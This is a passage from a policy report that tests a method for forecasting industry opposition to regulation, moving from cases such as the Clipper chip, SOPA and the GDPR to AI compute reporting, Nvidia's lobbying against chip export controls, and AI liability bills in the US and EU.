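The government eventually gave up on key escrow and loosened the export limits, but historians disagree about why. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the deciding factor was industry's claim that escrow would slow the American technology sector's growth abroad. If so, the costs to industry explain the outcome, and the privacy groups were helpful but not essential. But support in Congress suggests that a broader coalition mattered. In the late 1990s a bill to protect strong encryption won wide support in the House and, according to Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015), almost became law. Legislators could support it for the sake of either privacy or software exports, even if they cared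 little about the other. The two motives are hard to separate because nobody tried the same policy on an industry without foreign customers.

### SOPA, PIPA and the blackout

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the Protect Intellectual Property Act (PIPA) in the Senate were meant to stop foreign websites from sharing American films and music, and might have led to entire sites being blocked. Film studios, record companies, television networks and entertainment unions supported the bills. The rule predicts opposition from search engines and other online companies, and Google and Yahoo were among the companies that organized against them. *Protest exposes Silicon Valley Hollywood rivalry* (2012) described the fight as a test of which California industry had more influence in Washington.

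Then users joined in. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia closed its English-language site for 24 hours. Google's petition collected at least 4.5 million signatures, and organizers said more than 115,000 sites took part in the protest, according to the Pew Research Center. Over about a day and a half, more than a dozen members of Congress changed or clarified their positions in the protesters' favor. *Blackout Wednesday wrapup #3*, by the blogger sj (2012), counts among them six senators and two representatives who had sponsored or firmly supported the bills. Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid, who had strongly supported PIPA, withdrew it from the floor within days, according to ProPublica's *SOPA Opera*.

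The blackout got around the collective action problem by letting people take part in a minute or so and by showing them what they might lose, which made the stake feel larger than it probably was. A small group with a large audience did the organizing. Four and a half million people spending a minute each adds up to 75,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work, none of which would have appeared in a lobbying report.

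The bills' supporters said online companies had misled their users. Mike Nugent, who ran a coalition of studios and unions, complained to Claims Journal (2012) that the companies were protecting their business model from regulation and had told people the internet itself was at risk. He had a point about the companies' motives, since Google had a commercial reason to oppose SOPA and wrote the petition. But Wikipedia is a nonprofit written by volunteers, and many members of Congress said they heard plenty from internet users and little from the entertainment industry. The users' opposition to the bills was real even where a company had encouraged it.

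Users are unlikely to protest most AI safety measures, because they would hardly notice an audit or a published safety plan. They are more likely to protest a rule that took a popular chatbot offline or made people prove their identity to use it.

### The EU's data protection regulation

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012, and the EU adopted it in 2016. It gave people more control over their personal data and exposed companies to heavy fines. Almost every organization holds personal data, so the method predicts a very long list of opponents, led by American technology companies.

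Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, used the Netherlands' freedom of information law to obtain the letters that lobbyists had sent the government about the GDPR. The group's *The lobby-tomy 3* (2016) called the GDPR the most lobbied law so far. The lobbyists included an association speaking for Europe's 340,000 dentists, who keep patient records. A forecaster would have missed the dentists by listing only internet companies instead of asking who holds personal data.

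The main false alarm was about business. Atikcan and Chalmers found in *Choosing lobbying sides* that a company's economic sector best predicted its position. Banks and retailers faced unusual costs and had reason to lobby against the regulation, but the companies supporting it formed a larger, more varied group with more lobbying power. For many of these supporters, replacing a patchwork of national laws with one regulation may have been worth the cost of compliance.

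Other research suggests that American companies were more hostile and less successful. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019) argue in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* that foreign companies lose influence in the EU when the public is paying attention. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting, and the GDPR, until then obscure, became prominent. An earlier version of the study, *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, used leaked position papers from business groups to examine five key parts of the law. It found that American companies had the least influence where public attention was highest, because their money and political connections had become a liability.

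Both findings can be true, because a company can want a single European law and still fight a clause in it. Asking whether a company was for or against the GDPR is therefore too simple. The same company could be a hit on one provision and a false alarm on another. This is the best argument in these cases for scoring provisions instead of whole laws.

### The scorecard

| Measure | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Result |
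|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety law, 1966 | Carmakers, until they were losing | None | None | Passed, stricter than the president proposed |
| Airbag requirement, 1969 to 1991 | Carmakers | Consumer Alert | Autoworkers' union | Passed after 22 years |
| Limits on CFCs, 1974 to 1987 | CFC producers and users, until 1986 | None | DuPont and the Alliance, from 1986 | Treaty requiring a 50 percent cut |
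| Recombinant DNA bills, 1977 to 1978 | Universities and scientists | None, but scientists would be a miss if only money counted | Harvard, while the bill overrode local rules | No federal law |
| Clipper chip and export limits, 1990s | Computer and software companies | Privacy advocates and security experts | AT&T | Government dropped key escrow and loosened export limits |
| SOPA and PIPA, 2011 to 2012 | Online companies | Wikipedia's volunteers and millions of users | None | Withdrawn |
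| GDPR, 2012 to 2016 | American technology companies, banks and retailers | None | The companies that supported it | Passed |

In all seven rows, some of the groups that the measure would have burdened opposed it. This is good evidence for the simplest part of the theory, though weaker than it looks. Even if such groups fought only 65 percent of measures, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing opposition in all seven rows. The rows also aren't a random sample, and carmakers account for two of them.

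The method missed Consumer Alert, the privacy advocates and the people who signed Google's petition. These groups had no product to defend and acted on principle or to keep something they used. The false alarms were mostly companies or institutions that expected the measure to bring them a gain, such as a new market or relief from other rules. The autoworkers' union is the exception, since it had no obvious financial reason to support airbags and may have wanted safer cars for its members.

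The opponents burdened by the measures got what they wanted on recombinant DNA, the Clipper chip and SOPA. In each fight, some of the opponents had no profits at stake, and they could present the measure as a threat to free inquiry, privacy or the internet. Carmakers had few such allies in 1966, and they lost. They also lost on airbags, but only after two decades of delay. This pattern comes from only seven examples, but it fits Mark Smith's finding that the US Chamber of Commerce needed the public on its side.

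Public attention did not always favor regulation. It hurt the companies involved after General Motors hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, after scientists discovered the ozone hole, and after Edward Snowden's disclosures. It helped online companies oppose the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), because users thought the companies were defending something that users wanted too. Before predicting that public attention will weaken an industry, a forecaster should ask which side the public is likely to take.

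### Questions for the forecaster

Each mistake suggests a question to ask after listing the groups that would pay.

| Question | Case behind it | What to look for before the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who would sell the replacement, or do better if foreign rivals also had to comply? | DuPont | Low profits on the current product and research on a substitute |
| Who pays for the harm now? | Insurers and airbags | Groups with large claims or losses, and money for a lawsuit |
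| Whose work would need permission? | Scientists and recombinant DNA | Professional letters, especially from people who once asked for caution |
| Would the measure take away or change something that millions of people use? | SOPA and the ignition interlock | A popular product, and someone who can reach all its users at once |
| Would it give the government a power that both left and right distrust? | The Clipper chip | Joint statements by business and civil liberties groups |
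| Which other rules would it replace? | Harvard and Cambridge | Stricter state or local rules, already passed or on the way |
| Does a company oppose the whole measure or one clause? | The GDPR | Position papers that discuss individual provisions |
| What would the measure cost if everyone had to comply? | Ford's airbag estimates | The production volume behind the industry's figures |

SB 1047 is a fair test of some of these questions because none of them were drawn from the fight over it. A forecaster who asked the question about permission to work would have identified academics who depended on open models, and many of them did oppose the bill. The forecaster would also have correctly predicted no mass protest by users after asking the question about popular products, because the bill would not have taken away any existing chatbot.

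A forecaster should not give every question the same weight. Almost any AI bill gives the government some power that a civil liberties group might distrust, so listing every possible objector would produce many false alarms. Mass protests by users are rare enough that they should usually get a low probability, even when a bill affects a popular product. The question about other rules deserves more weight for AI bills in Congress, because many groups have already chosen sides based on preemption. For the remaining questions, the forecaster should look for an early sign like those in the last column before listing a group as a likely opponent. Groups without such a sign belong on a separate watch list.

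## Compute reporting and chip controls

A requirement to report large training runs or computing clusters to the government takes staff time from a few rich companies but costs them no sales, so the method predicts mild resistance to the reporting itself. Companies are likely to care more about the legal power behind the requirement, the security of the secrets they hand over, and the chance that officials will later ask for more. A measure that stops a chipmaker from selling its chips should meet much stronger resistance. American officials and legislators have proposed both kinds of measure since 2023, so a forecaster can compare them.

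### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

President Biden's October 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful AI models and from anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster. Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

The rule would have covered any training run of more than 10^26 computing operations and any tightly networked cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster that size needs roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which were widely used at the time. Running at full speed, it would reach the training threshold in just under 12 days. Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that virtually no model then in use had needed that much computing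 power.

Each quarter, these companies would have emailed Commerce a list of the training runs and clusters they planned for the next six months. Commerce would have replied with questions about how the company protected its models from theft, who held the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and what red-team testers, who look for dangerous flaws, had found. The company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

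Commerce estimated that the reports would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1 million, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies. Even if the estimate was ten times too low, each company would have paid less than $700,000 a year. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

### What the commenters asked for

Business groups mostly asked Commerce to make the rule easier to follow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports instead of quarterly ones. Its members thought Commerce had underestimated the hours required, because engineers, model testers, lawyers and staff who forecast customer demand would all have to contribute. The Chamber calculated that Commerce expected each company to spend at most 333 hours a year, but that figure comes from dividing 5,000 hours by 15, the largest number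 of companies Commerce thought possible. With only five companies, the estimate would be 1,000 hours each, so the Chamber understated the estimate it was criticizing.

SIIA (2024), the software trade association, supported the aims of the executive order but called quarterly reporting a significant burden and asked for better terms. That same season it had asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. Since SIIA's members and general outlook hardly changed in between, we can learn more about the measures by comparing its two responses than by comparing responses from different organizations.

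Safety groups wanted the reporting rule to go further. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, welcomed the rule and asked the Commerce Department to add a registry of AI chips and, over time, chips that could verify their own location. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, also recommended stronger requirements. The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, supported the rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* but warned that reporting would not guarantee responsible behavior.

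The mild tone of the business comments fits the prediction, but companies may simply have seen little reason to spend money fighting a rule they expected to disappear. Comments closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before a presidential election, and Donald Trump had promised to cancel the executive order.

### Authority, secrecy and the computing threshold

Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about whether American industry can supply the national defense. The Chamber did not challenge the use of this law in its comment. The objections came mostly from Republican politicians and free-market groups, who argued that Congress never meant the law to be used to regulate AI. In March 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI." As predicted, the legal authority drew more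 resistance than the paperwork, but the covered companies did not lead that resistance.

Commerce answered that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure. This is a good reason to ask about cybersecurity, but a weaker one to ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Commerce said that industry had to prepare for enemies who might use AI that way, but similar reasoning would let it ask a company about almost any danger.

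Companies could reasonably worry that the rule would expand, since under the proposed text Commerce's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. Before the first rule was final, supporters gave companies another reason by asking for a chip registry.

The comments raised the issue of secrecy, though gently. The Chamber asked Commerce to store the reports securely and exempt them from Freedom of Information Act requests. Commerce had already promised to keep them confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. Confidentiality protects companies against publication but not against theft. The reports would have gathered in one place the locations of the largest clusters, the measures protecting model weights, and the dangerous abilities that testers had found. Cryptographers had made a similar objection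 to the database of Clipper chip keys. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it.

Some critics thought computing power was the wrong thing to measure. Omaar (2024) questioned the thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The center's parent organization, ITIF, cited a paper by the AI researcher Sara Hooker in its own *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024). Hooker argued that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and methods let smaller models catch up with larger ones. ITIF also wanted Commerce to consider different reporting for open-source models.

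Defenders of thresholds reply that a company knows how much computing power it will use before it trains a model, when there is nothing yet to test. Commerce also planned to update the thresholds as the technology changed. Hooker's argument is probably weaker against a reporting duty than against a release ban. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer only has to file reports, whereas a ban could keep the model off the market. The argument still has force for dangerous models below the threshold, because the government would receive no reports about them.

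### How the rule ended

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never finished the rule. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Those complaints were about a very long order that also dealt with discrimination, immigration and workers, and the repeal ended the reporting duty along with the rest.

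The reporting duty depended on an executive order, which lasts only as long as the president wants it to, and one of the two main candidates had promised to revoke this one. The chance that the rule would survive was therefore at most the chance that he would lose, whatever the companies did. This was more useful for forecasting than the comments, which alone would probably have led a forecaster to expect quarterly reporting to become annual.

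The European Union put its reporting requirement in a law, which is harder to undo. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, though developers notify the Commission once per model rather than every quarter.

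Notifying the Commission takes almost no work, but it brings duties to test the model, secure it and report serious incidents. Those duties met resistance. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models, and the French developer Mistral lobbied against strict rules. A forecaster should therefore count the burden of the duties a report triggers as well as the work of writing it.

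California's SB 53 uses the threshold of 10^26 operations only to decide which developers it covers, but it requires the largest ones to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Trade groups called quarterly reports excessive there too, and the final law lets a developer propose a different schedule. Drafters seem able to settle objections to reporting frequency easily.

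### Nvidia's fight over sales to China

Nvidia's resistance to chip controls was far more expensive. Its first big target was the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of Chinese ones. Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers of chips to supply other countries. But Microsoft and Amazon, which are among Nvidia's largest customers and buy its chips for their cloud businesses, backed the bill, The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. Anthropic backed it too. The bill would have given all three companies priority over Chinese buyers.

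Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the GAIN AI Act, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Banks has an interest in making the campaign sound large, but nobody disputes that Nvidia lobbied against the act. The White House also sided with Nvidia, and in December 2025 Congress left the act out of the annual defense bill.

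In July 2026, three other bills became candidates for inclusion in the next defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The table gives their terms as Faisal described them in early December.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Nvidia and its rival AMD |
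| Chip Security Act | Have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Chipmakers, which would have to arrange the tracking |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China, with 150 days for allied governments to adopt similar rules | ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan |

In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, including the AI OVERWATCH Act (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led a $10 million push to sell more chips to China and spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department licenses chip exports (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*). Nvidia's lobbying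 reports had only supported listing the company as "probably opposed" to export limits, but it can now be listed as "opposed" to the AI OVERWATCH Act.

In early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still arguing that selling chips to China helps the United States (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). The reasoning is that Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will build on Chinese ones, and companies such as Huawei will grow into rivals. Supporters of the controls think the chips are the bigger danger. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said at a December 3 hearing that nobody outside Huang's circle and the administration wants the Chinese military using American AI (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

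The MATCH Act in effect answers Huang's argument, because Chinese companies would find it harder to replace Nvidia's chips without foreign chipmaking machines. It would work only if the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperated or the United States could compel compliance. The machine makers have a lot to lose, since ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China. Negotiators have already softened the bill so that ASML could service restricted machines there with American permission, instead of being banned from doing so.

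A forecaster who counted only the sales Nvidia would lose next year would have expected almost no resistance to the AI OVERWATCH Act, but the company fought it hard. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. American rules already keep Blackwell chips out of China, so the Act would remove the chance of future sales and the administration's freedom to allow them. That freedom is very valuable to a company with good access to the administration.

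### Tracking chips after the sale

Location tracking costs Nvidia much less than a ban, and the company has responded to it differently. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Yet Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the story.

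Even if Foster is right, a representative's statement that tracking is possible does not show that the company wants it. In 2025, Nvidia publicly argued that building kill switches or hidden access into chips would be a gift to hackers. Chinese officials had already asked the company whether its chips contained such features, so even a rumor of them could cost it sales.

Supporters can answer that finding out which country a chip is in doesn't require a way to shut it off. As drafted, the act would let Commerce choose among data center inspections, company statements, and estimates of a chip's location based on signal response times. These methods differ greatly in cost, so if the act passes, Nvidia and its association will probably focus on persuading Commerce to accept company statements.

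Nvidia has also started doing some of this voluntarily. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang testified, the company said it would require the software at foreign "neoclouds," smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Under Meckling's model, this would count as hedging, given how much pressure Nvidia was under by then.

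### The defense bill in December 2026

The pressure came from a scandal whose timing no forecaster could have predicted. Huang resigned in November over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. According to PBS News, reports had linked the former executive to Chinese intelligence, a link Huang disputes. CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that by November 12 House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing agreement in Congress on limiting chip exports.

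Lawmakers had put the bills forward in July, so the scandal can't explain why they were under consideration. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described them on November 10 as possible additions to the defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, then changed his position, signaling his support for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and that Scott's was the last approval they needed.

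As of December 4, leaders had not published the final text of the defense bill, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a provision in the final text has a very good chance of becoming law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said President Trump would have to sign the bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI favors tighter rules, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65 percent. He is an advocate, but the figure seems reasonable or even a little low now that Scott has agreed. The main reason for caution is that the GAIN AI Act was dropped at the same stage a year earlier.

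Nvidia spent heavily in both 2025 and 2026 and is now close to losing. The White House openly backed it in 2025. By 2026, chip controls were on national television and senators of both parties were competing to sound tougher. This fits the evidence that an administration's position and public attention affect the result more than money does.

### Cost per party

Reporting rules and chip controls differ most in how much the most affected company stands to lose. The reporting rule would have cost each of 15 companies about $67,000 a year, so no single company could have recouped the cost of a $10 million campaign against it. Even if all 15 had split the bill, they would have needed ten years of savings to recover the money. If a ban on Blackwell sales would cost Nvidia $1 billion in future profit (an invented figure), the same campaign would only need to lower the chance of a ban by just over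 one percentage point to be worth running.

A forecaster should record a rule's largest cost to any single party as well as its total cost, because the total alone can mislead. A rule that costs 15 companies $10 million each and a rule that costs one company $150 million are equally expensive for the industry. Under the first rule, a company that paid by itself for a $10 million campaign against it could at best break even, so each would wait for the others or leave the work to an association. Under the second rule, the one company would gain $140 million if the same campaign succeeded.

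Nvidia's behavior is the best evidence for this, because it shows how the same company responded to different measures. Nvidia lobbied the administration against a measure that threatened its sales, but said it would require some foreign customers to use software that can track their chips. The evidence has gaps, since tracking chips voluntarily is different from accepting a law that requires it, and the $10 million covered Nvidia's whole effort on China. The reporting rule is also an imperfect comparison, because many people expected it to end with the executive order.

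Trade associations will probably respond to a new compute reporting bill by asking for annual reports, secure storage and a narrow list of questions. Few companies will buy advertising or hire new lobbyists over it. More would if the bill let officials use the reports to stop a training run or refuse a chip sale, because a company could then lose billions of dollars over a single report.

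## Liability rules

A compute report costs a company a predictable amount every year. A liability rule may cost it nothing for years and then, if an AI system does enough damage, more than the company is worth. The rule can also reach businesses that only use the model, and a large judgment can wipe out investors in either kind of company. The method therefore predicts that liability rules will unite businesses in opposition more than any reporting duty would, and that trial lawyers and victims' groups will organize in support. The record supports only part of this prediction, because some of the loudest opponents of AI regulation say they want developers to be liable, and OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on a bill that would have shielded both of them.

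### Who pays under each rule

In an invented example, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and $2 million a year of extra safeguards would cut the chance to 1 in 2,000. The safeguards are worth buying because they reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million a year. Whether the developer buys them depends on who would pay for the harm.

| Rule | When the developer pays | Developer's expected yearly cost | Expected harm left to victims |
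|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Only if it didn't take reasonable care | $2 million | $5 million |
| Strict liability | Whenever its model causes the harm | $7 million | None |
| Safe harbor that requires the safeguards | Only if it didn't meet the standard | $2 million | $5 million |
| Safe harbor that requires only a published report | Only if it didn't publish | Almost nothing | $10 million |
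| Immunity | Never | Nothing | $10 million |

Under negligence, strict liability or the tougher safe harbor, a developer that skipped the safeguards could expect to pay $10 million a year, so it buys them. Strict liability costs the developer $5 million more than negligence and saves victims the same amount. It also spares victims from proving carelessness, so their lawyers would probably prefer it and developers would probably fight it hardest. The tougher safe harbor, which requires the safeguards, costs the same as negligence in this example, but developers would probably still prefer it because they would learn the standard in advance rather than from a jury.

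The table assumes that every victim sues and every court rules correctly. In practice, many victims can't show which company caused the harm. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) therefore adds another option, a no-fault fund that pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame.

Most American proposals borrow from product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Some courts have begun to apply it to AI. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model state bill that treats a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model. Judges would look at human control, security and testing before release to decide whether the model was defective. The institute's second model bill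 declares frontier development an "abnormally dangerous activity," a category that courts have long applied to work such as blasting. The developer would owe damages for any catastrophic harm its model caused, even without proof of a defect.

### An audit bill against a lawsuit

Even the careful developer in the example expects strict liability to cost it $5 million a year for harm it couldn't prevent. Suppose an audit mandate would cost $3 million a year, the large developer is worth $500 billion, a start-up facing the same risk is worth $100 million, and neither company has insurance.

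| | Large developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, each year | $3 million | $3 million |
| Audit as a share of the company's value | 0.0006% | 3% |
| Most that a $10 billion judgment could take | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Share of the company lost | 2% | All of it |
| Expected yearly loss from the judgment | $5 million | $50,000 |

The two costs look similar for the large developer only because the example assumes a known probability. If the true chance is 1 in 20,000, liability costs $500,000 a year, a sixth of the audit. If it is 1 in 200, liability costs $50 million, almost 17 times the audit. The costs are equal at about 1 in 3,300, and no one can estimate the risk that precisely. Executives can budget for an audit, so they might accept one and still fight a liability rule that would probably cost them less.

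The start-up's owners can't lose more than the company, so on these figures they should much prefer liability to audits. Yet many start-ups opposed SB 1047 even though it exempted them. One reason is that audit mandates usually exempt small companies, so these start-ups would face an average liability cost of $50,000 a year but no audit cost. Another is that founders can't spread their risk. Suppose a founder has $99 million in the company and $1 million in savings, and finds losing a given percentage of their wealth equally bad however wealthy they are, as economists often assume. The founder would pay about $230,000 a year to remove the risk, more than four times its average cost. An investor with small stakes in 100 start-ups would pay much closer to the average cost for each one, but would bear that cost for all 100.

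### Businesses that use AI, insurers and lawyers

Banks, retailers and airlines now run AI agents, and it is often unclear whether they or the developer would pay for an agent's mistakes, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. This uncertainty gives deployers (businesses that use AI models) a reason to oppose a vague liability bill. A bill that clearly made developers pay should win over some deployers. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void contracts in which a frontier developer passes its liability on to its business customers, and small companies have good reason to like that clause.

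Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Under the bill, a deployer could be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. For example, a retailer whose chatbot ran on a foreign model might be the only company left to sue. The method predicts that deployers will fight this clause, even if they are content with the rest of the bill.

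Insurers could end up on either side. In late 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. A company that loses this cover is more exposed to lawsuits, so it will probably resist any rule that leaves the loss with deployers. Insurers that pay AI claims can often recover the money from whoever caused the harm, so their interests are opposed to those of developers. Insurers had a similar stake in the fight over airbags.

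Trial lawyers have an unusually large stake. They often take about a third of what their clients win, so a $10 billion judgment could earn them more than $3 billion. Families who say a chatbot has harmed their children can organize, unlike the unknown victims of a future catastrophe. Three parents testified at the hearing where Durbin previewed the AI LEAD Act, and Hawley compared suing an AI company to suing the maker of a defective toy car, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), an advocacy group, endorsed the bill within days. This may be why Congress's first serious liability bill focused on consumers and children rather than catastrophes.

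### The directive the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in September 2022. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI prove their case and let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*. On February 11, 2025, the Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement," and it formally withdrew it that October.

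Representatives of technology companies objected to the proposed AI Liability Directive, saying that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive already dealt with the problem, while consumer groups wanted the new law, according to Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations*. The European Parliament's consumer protection committee also objected. It called the proposal premature and unnecessary and asked the committee in charge to propose rejecting it, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

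The directive's supporters in Parliament blamed industry pressure for its withdrawal. A Commission official told the consumer protection committee that the main reason was the difficulty of the proposal itself, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The announcement also came just after Vice President JD Vance had criticized European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have played a part, but notes that the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit. Because governments, legislators and companies were all unenthusiastic, the case can't show how much the companies mattered.

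Ranking liability proposals by how much companies stood to lose would have given the wrong forecast for two European directives. The revised Product Liability Directive is strict, and its rules apply from December 9, 2026, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The AI Liability Directive would mainly have helped victims with evidence. The ranking would have predicted more trouble for the strict directive, but it became law and the milder one failed. The most likely explanation is that Europe had had strict product liability since 1985, so the revision updated a rule that already applied to companies. They could also cite it as a reason not to pass anything else. Whether a measure changes the status quo seems to matter more than how much companies stand to lose.

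### Liability bills in Congress

| Proposal | Who would pay | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Harm from an AI system, treated as a product |
| Trump America AI Act, draft of March 2026 | Developers and deployers | Failing to prevent foreseeable harm |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, October 2026 | Developers and operators | Hacking by AI agents |
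| CLAIM Act, draft of October 2026 | Developers | Harm to third parties, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Developers | Models' unintended actions against third parties |

Liability bills have attracted more Republican sponsors than most AI safety measures. Hawley sponsored two of these bills, the second with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote the Trump America AI Act. Her draft would override certain state AI rules but let states give people greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

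The bills differ most in whether a careful company would be liable. Hawley and Murphy's bill would make developers liable if they failed to set reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, a standard close to negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make them liable however careful they had been, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. But the Hawley-Murphy bill carries criminal as well as civil penalties, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Executives may fear prosecution more than a judgment that shareholders would pay, so they won't necessarily fight the CLAIM Act harder.

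The AI LEAD Act would apply to lawsuits filed after it passed even if the harm came earlier, which the National Law Review warned could raise questions of due process and fairness. This is also likely to unite companies against the bill, because they can't go back and redesign old models.

The strongest evidence that liability provokes opposition across industries comes from California, where land title companies and fuel retailers opposed SB 1047 and then ignored SB 53, which created no such liability. The federal bills have not yet had a comparable test. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) attacked the AI LEAD Act as a threat to American AI and the economy, but it is commentary rather than organized opposition, and companies have little reason to spend money fighting a bill that isn't moving.

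### A shield in Illinois

Companies can also ask for less liability than they have now. In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, which would protect frontier developers from liability for the worst outcomes, including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it (Fortune, 2026).

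To qualify for the shield, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a transparency report, according to the bill's text from the Illinois General Assembly. It could skip these steps if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The shield would not cover intentional or reckless conduct, according to Wired's reporting, quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), but it would still protect ordinary carelessness. Because the developer would write the protocol itself, the shield is much closer to the safe harbor that requires only a published report than to the one that requires real safeguards. Oddly, a developer whose carelessness injured 99 people could face ordinary lawsuits, while one whose carelessness injured 100 could be shielded.

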